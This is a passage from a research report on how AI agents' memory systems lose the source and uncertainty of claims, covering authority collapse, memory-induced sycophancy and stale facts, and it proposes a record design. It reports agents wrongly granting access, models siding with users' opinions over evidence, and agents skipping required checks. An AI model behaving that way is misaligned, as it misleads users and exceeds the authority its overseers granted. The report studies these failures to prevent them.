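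Some expressions of doubt worked much better than others. Four of the five models treated "reportedly" exactly like a flat statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted in 18 of 19 approvals that the claim came from unverified memory, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt. Recording uncertainty therefore does not ensure that an agent will act on it, even when the agent acknowledges it.

The same failure occurs even when nobody says anything false. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice had been an administrator and later lost that status. When someone mentioned the change in the same session, both products updated the memory, and the agent did not wrongly grant any of the 16 requests. When the change happened outside the recorded conversation, both products still recorded her as an administrator, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. A memory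 system cannot record a change that nobody reports, but it can record when it learned a fact and how firmly the speaker stated it, which the stored statements in these tests did not show.

To check that the rewriting was responsible, Kwon compared both products with a store that kept every remark word for word. The products rewrote the remark about Alice as fact in all five phrasings Kwon tried, while the verbatim store never did. When four other language models did the extraction for mem0, each also removed the doubt in at least four of the five phrasings. But keeping the original words protected only Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other four models still granted Alice's requests, perhaps because "a user noted Alice was promoted" expresses little doubt.

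Kwon tried several remedies:

- A label marking the record as unverified lowered wrongful approvals with mem0 from 72% of requests to between 28% and 52%.
- An instruction to distrust the record and refer any decision that depended on it to a person stopped wrongful approvals in the access test. It also stopped the agent from using correct records.
- An instruction to the extracting model to preserve doubts and attributions cut wrongful approvals from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on claims that were confident to begin with.
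- A reliable staff directory alongside the memory brought wrongful approvals down to zero, with no unnecessary referrals, in all three models tested.

The directory worked because it gave the agent something to check the note against. Kwon made sure the directory was correct, so the result doesn't show what happens when it is also out of date. The tests were small and used invented scenarios. Most of these were about access to files, although the main result also held for an agent that approved spending.

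Keeping the source in a note may also help little if the note preserves the speaker's exaggeration, as Claude Opus 4.5's note about the Yeats lines did in the AI Village.

### What a source entitles an agent to do

A true claim can be a poor basis for action if it came from the wrong person. Suppose an assistant suggests dropping a dataset, the supervisor doesn't reply, and the memory later reads "The supervisor decided to drop the dataset." The suggestion may have been sensible, but nobody made that decision. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse, which occurs when consolidation preserves a claim but erases the information about its source that determined what an agent could do with it.

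The AuthMem-Bench benchmark contains 350 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair include the same claim and lead to the same later task. The agent should act on the claim in the conversation where the user states it directly, but not in the one where it comes only from a source such as an outside document or the assistant itself. The researchers tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, five of them adapted from existing systems, on seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

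Claims from unauthorised sources gained too much authority in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, mem0's original instructions with GPT-5.5, stored none of these claims, so it had none to misrepresent. Across all combinations, the systems gave too much authority to 17.8% of the unauthorised claims, but this figure is low partly because they left out another 74.0%. Of the claims they did store, about two thirds gained too much authority.

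When the researchers told the models which passage to remember, the share of claims stored with too much authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%, simply because the models stored more claims. Asking the models to also record who made each claim, how uncertain it was and any endorsement of it reduced the share to 9.9%. A research agent told to remember everything important may therefore also need an explicit instruction to record the source of each claim.

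Zhan and colleagues next gave the models ready-made memories and measured how often the models took an action when it was prohibited and how often they completed it when it was permitted. The figures are percentages averaged over the seven models.

| What the memory contained | Prohibited action taken | Permitted action completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claim only | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5 | 53.6 |
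| Claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Claim with a separate authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| Claim with its source and a label | 2.7 | 53.9 |

Given only the claim, the models couldn't distinguish the two cases and acted about equally often in both. The general warning reduced both rates by about the same amount, so the models became more hesitant but no better at telling the cases apart. Training a model only to refute challenges has a similar effect on resistance and receptiveness. Only labels prevented most of the prohibited actions without also preventing permitted ones.

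These labels worked much better than Kwon's "unverified" tag, which may be partly because Kwon tested several older models. When the memory had a label but didn't describe the source, GPT-5.4 mini still took the prohibited action in 33.1% of cases, while the other six models did so in fewer than 2%.

The labels can be generated automatically. In a full test that started from the original conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories, Qwen3.7-Max identified the message each memory came from, and a fixed rule turned the type of source into a label. Gemini then acted on the memories. The labels cut its prohibited actions from 59 of 350 cases to none, while the number of permitted actions it completed went from 139 to 140. Gemini still failed most permitted tasks, partly because the memory often lacked the necessary claim.

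AuthMem-Bench gives the user's statements the most authority and a tool's output the least, which makes sense when the question is what the user wants. A research agent would need a different rule for factual questions such as whether a dataset contains errors, because a test's output is usually better evidence than the supervisor's opinion. Labels based on the speaker also can't separate what the supervisor has checked from what she has only heard. An agent needs to record both who may decide a matter and what each factual claim is based on.

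### Remembered opinions

A memory store can also lead a model to use a user's opinions when answering questions that don't call for them. In one example from MemSyco-Bench, a user recalls learning at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, and the model is later asked, in neutral terms, whether it is. Xiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of such factual questions correctly without memories, but only 56% to 63% with a memory system. Qwen3-8B fell from 49.1% to between 26% and 36%. Giving the models the full conversation lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the way memory systems shorten or select text isn't the only cause.

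Xiang and colleagues call this memory-induced sycophancy, but the test can't show whether the models agreed because the user held the view or because they took the user's recollection as evidence about the Great Wall. In the second case, the models might improve if the memory separated opinions from evidence.

Another task set a user's preference against objective evidence, such as a favourite laptop against one with better specifications. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy ranged from 0.7% to 84.3%, depending on the memory system. Some of the worst results had more to do with missing information than with deference to the user. In the Qwen3-8B runs, LightMem and SuperMemory failed in over 95% of cases without having retrieved the information the answer required. But Qwen3-8B also got fewer than 1% right when it could see the entire conversation, so access to the evidence was not enough.

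The researchers tried two prompts on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A reminder to use memory only when appropriate raised accuracy on the evidence conflicts by 31.6 points when the model saw the full conversation, but it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the model should have used the memory. Asking "Are you sure?" reduced average accuracy in all four settings, by 9.9 to 27.7 points. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the question reinforces answers based on memory. The persuasion experiments suggest another explanation, that models give up correct answers when questioned. Either way, asking a model to reconsider is useful only with new evidence or a specific check.

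Real users' histories can have a similar effect. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) at MIT and Penn State asked 38 college students to use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave models either the conversations or a memory profile summarising each student, and asked the models for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from online posts by people who other readers had judged to have behaved badly. The researchers measured how often a model failed to suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

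Memory profiles raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The original conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The profiles may therefore encourage agreement more than the conversations they summarise, but they came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which could account for much of the difference. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either profiles or conversations, and Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable only with the conversations.

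*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems across several sessions, and it also reports that such systems may increase sycophancy. None of this research involved scientific judgements. An agent that remembers its supervisor's favourite hypothesis might interpret weak results too generously. Testing this would require giving the agent the same results with and without the memory.

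### From a passing remark to a lasting belief

A single consolidation step can change what an agent does next, even without new evidence. Suppose a supervisor returns from a conference and tells the warm-up agent that someone there may have said models of this size need a long warm-up, though she could have misheard. The agent had put the probability that they do at 0.33, or odds of 0.5. A report this vague might justify a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability to 0.43. The agent should still test short warm-ups.

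At the end of the session, the system consolidates the conversation and stores "Seven-billion-parameter models require a long warm-up", with that day's date. In the next session, the agent does not see that the claim came from the supervisor or that she was unsure of it. If the agent treats the note as an established finding with a likelihood ratio of 20, the odds that the claim is true rise from 0.5 to 10, and the probability rises to 0.91. The agent then drops the short warm-ups from the experiment to save computing time.

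Because the agent follows the note, all fifteen runs use long warm-ups. They finish normally, so the agent gets no evidence that the note is wrong. The agent writes in its report that it used a long warm-up "as required", and the next consolidation stores this as another memory. An agent that treated the two notes as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 20 again and reach a probability of 0.995, although both notes come from the same half-remembered remark.

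The numbers are invented, and none of these experiments followed a research agent through the whole sequence. But Kwon observed the central step, in which consolidation removes the doubt and the agent acts on the consolidated memory.

How easily the agent recovers depends on how the supervisor corrects the note. If she says in the same session that she misheard, mem0 and LangMem would probably correct the memory, as they did when someone mentioned that Alice had lost her administrator status. If she remarks a month later that a student trained a similar model without any warm-up, she contradicts the note only by implication, and LightMem seldom updated memories in such cases. The agent might then store the student's result but keep planning around the old note.

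## Memory designs and how they have been tested

The design of the agent's memory store determines whether the student's result replaces the agent's note about long warm-ups. It sets what the store holds, how the store handles a new statement, and which statements the agent sees when it needs them. Most designs are meant to keep facts up to date, and most of their tests treat the newest statement as true.

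### Memories that add, update and delete

When mem0 or LangMem extracts a statement from a message, it searches the store for similar ones. In mem0's documented design, a language model then compares the new statement with the old ones and decides whether to add it, update or delete an old one, or do nothing. LangMem also lets a model add and rewrite statements, but doesn't delete any by default. When the agent queries the store, it receives the statements closest in meaning to its question.

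Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, gave two releases of mem0 a statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that he rode for TotalEnergies. Release 0.1.118 updated its memory and kept only the newer team. Release 2.0.11 stored both statements, because its normal way of adding memories no longer updates or deletes anything, and it ranked the older team first. Results from one release of mem0, including Kwon's, may therefore not hold for others.

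ERASE, a research method, edits its stored facts before adding a new statement. It retrieves the five facts closest to the statement, and a model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one.

All these designs can correct only the memories their search finds. If a new statement is false, an update may also permanently erase the true one.

### Facts with a period of validity

Zep, a commercial memory system, and Graphiti, the open-source engine behind it, store facts as a graph. For example, the cyclist Sagan and his team are two points in the graph, and the link between them records that he rides for the team. When a later statement contradicts a link, the system keeps the link and records when it stopped being valid. This is useful in research, where an agent may need to know which release of a dataset was current when it ran an earlier experiment.

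Marking links as expired helps the agent only if the search uses those marks. Murshed found that Graphiti recorded most changes correctly, but its default search returned expired links alongside valid ones. For 96 of 150 questions, it ranked an expired link above a valid one. The current fact came first for only 34.7% of the questions. Moving the valid links to the top raised that share to 83.3% without changing what Graphiti had stored.

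### Revision that follows dependencies

Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, a prototype meant for cases where a change in one fact undermines another. It sorts memories into ten areas of a user's life, such as health and transport, and divides each area into narrower slots, such as the user's current way of commuting.

When the cyclist mentions a broken leg, CUPMEM extracts the change and files it under health. It then predicts which other areas the change could affect, and collects old memories from those areas and from a limited search of the rest of the store. A language model keeps each old memory active, marks it as stale or replaces it. It can also mark a slot as unknown, which suits this example because the injury makes cycling unlikely but doesn't reveal how the user now gets to work. At read time, CUPMEM identifies the question's assumptions, checks them against the stored decisions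 and answers only from active memories.

With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM scored 68.0% on STALE, compared with 8.7% for the model alone, 17.8% with LightMem, 8.3% with mem0 and 6.0% with Zep. It gained most on questions that assumed an outdated fact, answering 78% correctly when that same fact had changed and 75% when a related one had. GPT-4o-mini alone got none of these right. CUPMEM did less well on practical tasks, at 32% and 43%, which suggests that marking a memory as stale doesn't guarantee a good plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% on those tasks without any memory system.

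Every scenario in STALE contains a real change, so a system that retired old memories too readily would lose few points. A version for research would also need to cover different areas, such as hardware, software versions, datasets and methods, and someone would have to work out how they affect one another.

### Several beliefs with scores

BeliefMem, from Liao and colleagues, stores several conclusions about the same matter. After a few timeouts, it might record both that API X has failed and that the service is limiting requests. Each conclusion gets a starting score between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how strongly a language model thinks the observation supports it. A further observation of strength *s* that supports a conclusion with score *p* changes the score as follows:

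new score = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − s)

For example, an observation of strength 0.6 raises a score of 0.7 to 0.88. The maximum score is 0.99. If an observation supports a competing conclusion, the score drops to 0.25 and BeliefMem archives the old value. When the agent reads its memory, it sees up to four conclusions about each matter, with their scores. The model estimates these scores, and they need not add up to 1.

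On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a Qwen3-Next-80B agent with BeliefMem completed 59.9% of the tasks when its memory drew on half of the available experience and 58.7% when it drew on all of it. ReadAgent, the next-best system, completed 54.0%, mem0 completed 39.8%, and an agent without memory completed 22.4%.

On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, GPT-4o-mini with BeliefMem averaged 42.4 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers. mem0 averaged 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it, but 41.0 in its developers' results. BeliefMem's improvement over the higher figure is small, at 1.4 points.

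Keeping the alternatives seems to matter more than the exact scores, at least in the household tasks. When BeliefMem stored only the likeliest conclusion, its success rate fell to 28.7%. When it stored all the conclusions but hid their scores from the agent, the rate was 51.8%.

Another experiment planted 102 false conclusions in memory and followed them with ten observations, some true and some misleading. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of the false conclusions as a memory that kept only one conclusion, and took 4.75 updates on average. Because all the planted conclusions were false, the experiment measured receptiveness to correction when some of the evidence was misleading. It didn't test whether BeliefMem would keep a correct belief when somebody argued against it.

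### Fixed rules for freshness

A program can also decide which fact is current by applying a fixed rule, such as preferring the latest date. Reddy and Challaram (2026) propose such a procedure in *Don't ask the LLM to track freshness* and test it on the collection of numbered statements that Poikarayil and colleagues also used. But according to Poikarayil and colleagues, that comparison changed the method of resolving conflicts, the prompt, the format and the temperature setting at once, so it can't show how much the rule helped.

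Murshed tested several fixed rules under the same conditions. The StaleBench benchmark uses 468 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or a politician's office. The memory receives the statements in chronological order and must then answer questions like "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?" The question names the person but not the team, so it matches the old and new statements about equally well. This separates the problem of choosing between stored versions of a fact from that of missing knowledge.

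The table shows, in percent, how often the current fact came first in the search results and how often two models answered correctly from the first five results.

| Rule | Current fact first | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, with years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 46.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 |
| Keep everything, put the newer of the two best matches first | 92.5 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 |
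| Overwrite a statement with similar wording | 85.9 | 87.4 | 87.2 | 92.9 |
| Overwrite a statement with the same full name | 97.2 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.9 |

Putting the newer fact first doubled how often it was the top result but made Qwen's answers much worse. The old fact was still in the context, now closer to the question, and Qwen tended to answer with the last fact it was given. When Murshed reversed the order of the results, Qwen's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 70.3%.

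To confirm that the leftover facts caused the errors, Murshed compared two memories that returned the same first result for all 468 questions. One kept the old versions and the other removed them. Qwen answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with the old versions present and 98.3% without them. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 68.4% and 97.9%.

Showing the year of each statement nearly closed this gap. Of the fixes that worked, it adds the fewest tokens, only a few per memory, but the dates must be correct. Newer models may handle undated facts better than these two do.

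### Recognising the same fact

Overwriting works only if the system can tell that two statements concern the same fact. This was unusually easy in StaleBench's main test. Every statement gave its subject's full name, and the 468 facts concerned 467 different subjects, so a program could identify the fact from the name alone. But a research agent might store twenty facts about one dataset, and overwriting by name would delete the stored licence when a new size was recorded.

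Murshed made the task harder by using short names in later statements, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. With this change, the share of questions for which the current fact came first fell from 97.2% to 16.9% for the version of the program that overwrote facts by exact name, and from 85.9% to 51.3% for the version that relied on similar wording. Research notes have the same problem, since "Qwen3.6-35B-A3B", "the 35B model" and "the new Qwen" may all refer to one model.

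A program that compared short sequences of letters did better, at 71.4%. Applying it to the question as well as the stored statements raised this to 83.1%, and giving the program a complete list of short names raised it to 91.2%. None of these steps needed a language model.

Matching the statements with GLM-4.6 instead of the matching programs gave 84.6% with full names and 45.9% with short ones. GLM-4.6 was usually given the right candidate but did not mark it as the same fact. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the programs had a list of all the names and GLM-4.6 didn't.

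### Deployed systems and the updating model

Murshed ran mem0, Graphiti, LangMem and a reconstruction of ERASE on 150 of the facts. A language model managed each memory, and Qwen2.5-14B then answered the questions without seeing dates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Model managing the memory | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Keep everything | None | 57.3 | 42.7 |
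| mem0 0.1.118 | Qwen2.5-14B | 72.0 | 50.0 |
| mem0 2.0.11 | Qwen2.5-14B | 62.7 | 58.0 |
| Graphiti, default search | Qwen2.5-14B | 59.3 | 43.3 |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | Qwen2.5-14B | 89.3 | 77.3 |
| LangMem | Qwen2.5-14B | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| LangMem | GLM-4.6 | 61.3 | 41.3 |
| ERASE | Qwen2.5-14B | 86.7 | 80.7 |
| ERASE | GLM-4.6 | 98.0 | 81.3 |
| Letter matching on statements and questions | None | 100.0 | 92.0 |

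A stronger model didn't always manage the memory better. GLM-4.6 improved ERASE by 11 points with full names, but made LangMem 22 points worse. With LangMem, it merged separate statements into career histories that listed old and current teams together. A quarter of the top memories also included a year after 2020, when the statements ended, because GLM-4.6 had added information it learned in training. An agent reading the memory couldn't tell these additions from what somebody had reported.

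The model's effect on mem0 depended on the prompt. The standard prompt is written to extract facts about the user. GLM-4.6 followed it literally and extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 statements, which were all about other people. With a broader prompt, answers using mem0 0.1.118 were 80.7% correct with GLM-4.6 and 67.3% with Qwen. Graphiti's results barely changed with the model, because its default search did not use the model's decisions.

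Letter matching did best partly because the test suited it, since the statements came from templates and the program had the list of names. The test also used only 150 facts and one answering model, so small differences between the systems mean little.

### Tokens, delay and lost facts

With Qwen2.5-14B running locally, Graphiti took 3.6 hours to process 329 statements, or about 39 seconds and 3.9 model calls per statement. LangMem took about 34 seconds and 1.3 calls per statement, ERASE about 5 seconds and one call, and mem0 about 11 seconds. Letter matching needed no model calls. An agent can do this processing in the background, but a correction may then arrive too late for the next decision.

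ERASE was the fastest of the four systems, but it lost facts. When Qwen managed the memory, it deleted some facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and the search results no longer contained any version of 13.3% of the facts. With GLM-4.6, this happened for only 1.3%. Marking old facts as expired avoids such losses. In Murshed's tests, this method was as accurate as overwriting when the program matched facts well, although the store held about twice as many statements.

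Liao and colleagues report that BeliefMem used fewer tokens per answer on LoCoMo than the competing systems, but needed more computation than simpler memories when storing and merging. Its settings allow up to 30 matters with four conclusions each, so the agent may read as many as 120 conclusions for one question. CUPMEM probably needs several model calls per session, since it extracts changes, predicts their effects and judges old memories before anyone asks a question.

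### Why "newest wins" favours the latest persuader

Systems that prefer the newest statement do well on StaleBench because each statement arrives when it becomes true. But when Murshed delivered the older statement last for half of the facts, the score for overwriting by full name fell from 97.2% to 48.6%. A research agent that reads an old review after a new paper could similarly replace newer information with older information. Comparing dates instead of order of arrival restored the score to 97.2%, but scrambling the dates reduced it to 48.8%.

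Dating claims correctly does not protect an agent from a person who is wrong. If a colleague argues today for a weak method that an experiment ruled out last month, her claim is newer than the experiment. A memory that always keeps the newest claim therefore always yields, with perfect receptiveness and no resistance.

BeliefMem is less extreme, but its update rule has a similar weakness. Suppose many observations have raised a correct belief's score to 0.99. A single claim for a competing conclusion, however weak, cuts that score to 0.25, and the new conclusion starts at 0.7 or more. The correct belief stays visible, and one supporting observation of strength 0.8 would raise it to 0.85 and cut the competing one to 0.25. The two conclusions could therefore switch order with every message. This follows from the published rule and isn't an observed result.

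With a high bar for revision, by contrast, a confident colleague would rarely mislead an agent, but the agent would keep working with outdated models. Suppose it replaces a belief only when the probability of a change exceeds 0.9. In the earlier small-model example, passing that bar would take three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, so the agent would ignore the first two people who told it about a real change.

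Moving the bar only exchanges one error for the other, unless the memory also takes account of each claim's age, source and evidence.

### Which errors the tests cover

The table compares the tests of each design on outdated facts and on false or doubtful claims.

| Design | Outdated facts | False or doubtful claims |
|---|---|---|
| mem0 and LangMem | Mixed results in StaleBench, depending on release and model | Stored a casual remark as fact in Kwon's tests |
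| Zep and Graphiti | Low scores with default settings; Graphiti much better with valid facts first | Not measured in these studies |
| CUPMEM | 68.0% on STALE | Not measured |
| BeliefMem | No direct test on facts that changed | Corrected planted errors, but no test of keeping a correct belief |
| Newest wins | Very good when dates and matching are right | Not measured, but accepts any newer claim by design |
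| Singh's memory based on Bayes' rule | Perfect when given the true reliability of each source | Resisted repeated false claims, but also blocked honest corrections from distrusted sources |

Singh's experiments come closest to testing one design against both errors, but they used synthetic statements. StaleBench excludes disputed corrections and cases where it is unclear whether a new statement replaces an old one, which are often the most important cases in research.

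Keeping expired facts makes mistakes easier to undo but doesn't prevent them. If Graphiti recorded the colleague's mistaken claim as current, the old finding would still be in the graph, but the agent would act on the new claim until somebody noticed the error.

### Proposals, findings and failed trials

A memory system used for research needs to distinguish findings from proposals, which summaries tend to mix. Personal assistants seldom need this distinction. A finding rests on a result or a source, while a proposal is something a person or an agent thinks would be worth doing or believing.

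A simple safeguard is to store proposals and findings separately. Each proposal would name the speaker, and the agent could move it to the findings only by attaching a supporting run, dataset or document. The agent could then consider a persuasive colleague's proposal without treating it as a result. Zhan and colleagues tested similar labels, although theirs concerned authority rather than evidence. Separate storage does not address staleness, since a well-supported finding can still become outdated.

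Sibyl-AutoResearch, an automated research system, routes lessons from failed trials to later plans. In the Hanabi project, a lesson shown to the agent whenever it edited the imports might have stopped it from restoring the unmaintained package. The agent could easily miss the same lesson in a long log.

Lessons from failures can also mislead later plans. The lesson "batches of 128 crash" stops being true when the lab buys graphics cards with more memory, but an agent that follows it will never discover that. If the agent in the tabular-data project had passed on its hasty rejections as firm lessons, its mistake would have been harder to undo. A lesson should state the conditions of the trial and how strong the evidence was.

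### A memory record for research

This report proposes the following record based on the evidence, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It combines dates, sources, reasons and checks, each of which has some support from the experiments or from belief revision theory. Both examples come from the warm-up project and use an invented software library.

| Field | A fact about software | A choice of method |
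|---|---|---|
| Claim | In version 4 of the training library, `warmup_steps` sets the length of the warm-up | Compare warm-up lengths by accuracy on problems that the models haven't trained on |
| Source | The library's documentation for version 4 | The agent's own pilot experiment |
| Evidence | In a short run, the learning rate rose for the requested number of steps | The model with the best score on its training problems came fourth of five on new ones |
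| Date seen | March 3 | March 5 |
| Expected lifetime | Half-life of 12 months | Half-life of 10 years, unless the dataset changes |
| Dependent decisions | The training script and all fifteen runs | The choice of the best warm-up length and the main chart |
| Way to check | Train for ten steps and read the learning rate in the log | Score two saved models on 200 new problems |

**The library changes its interface.** On September 3, after seven of the fifteen runs, the lab installs version 5 of the library. This version ignores `warmup_steps` without an error message, so the remaining runs would finish normally but with no warm-up.

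The agent has two reasons to check the claim before continuing, since the record limits it to version 4 and, by the half-life formula, a six-month-old fact of this kind has a 29% chance of being out of date. It runs the ten-step test, which takes a few minutes and shows that the learning rate no longer rises. It then reads the new documentation, finds the replacement argument and tests it.

The agent adds a record for version 5 and keeps the old one, marked as valid for version 4 only. It uses the list of dependent decisions to find the training script and the eight remaining runs. The seven finished runs are still valid because the old argument worked when they ran. But version 5 may differ in other ways, so the agent should repeat one of the finished runs on version 5 before combining old and new results.

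Under a "newest wins" rule, the agent would also have adopted the new argument once it read the documentation. The record adds a reason to look for the change and a way to find out which runs it affects.

**A colleague argues for a weak method.** The next day, a colleague tells the agent it should compare the models by their scores on the training problems. She says that this is the standard measure, that she is certain of it, and that new problems only add noise.

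The agent stores this as a proposal under her name, with no evidence attached. Her certainty doesn't change the proposal's weight. If she repeats the claim on Friday, the agent adds the date to the same entry instead of counting a second source. The agent keeps the existing choice because it rests on a pilot result that she hasn't addressed. But scoring two saved models is quick, so the agent can run the stored check and show her the outcome.

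Suppose she later says that a third of the new problems have wrong answers in the answer key. This is a claim about the evidence, and the agent can test it by working through a sample of the problems. If she is right, the agent should correct the answer key, score the models again and reconsider its choice. An agent whose memory led it to reject challenges to its methods would have missed this error.

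The record could fail at several points. A language model would probably fill in most of the fields, and Singh's tests show that a model can mistake confident wording for reliability. The system also has to match a message about "the new release" to the right record, a problem that several systems failed to solve in StaleBench. Even a correct label may have no effect on the agent's behaviour, as Zhan and colleagues found with GPT-5.4 mini.

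Records of this kind are also longer than ordinary notes. Twenty of them would take up 4,000 tokens, at a rough estimate of 200 each, compared with about 400 for twenty one-line notes. The agent could normally see only the claim, its date and whether it is a finding or a proposal, and open the full record before an expensive decision. A program should trigger that step, since agents in the case studies often skipped checks that their instructions required.
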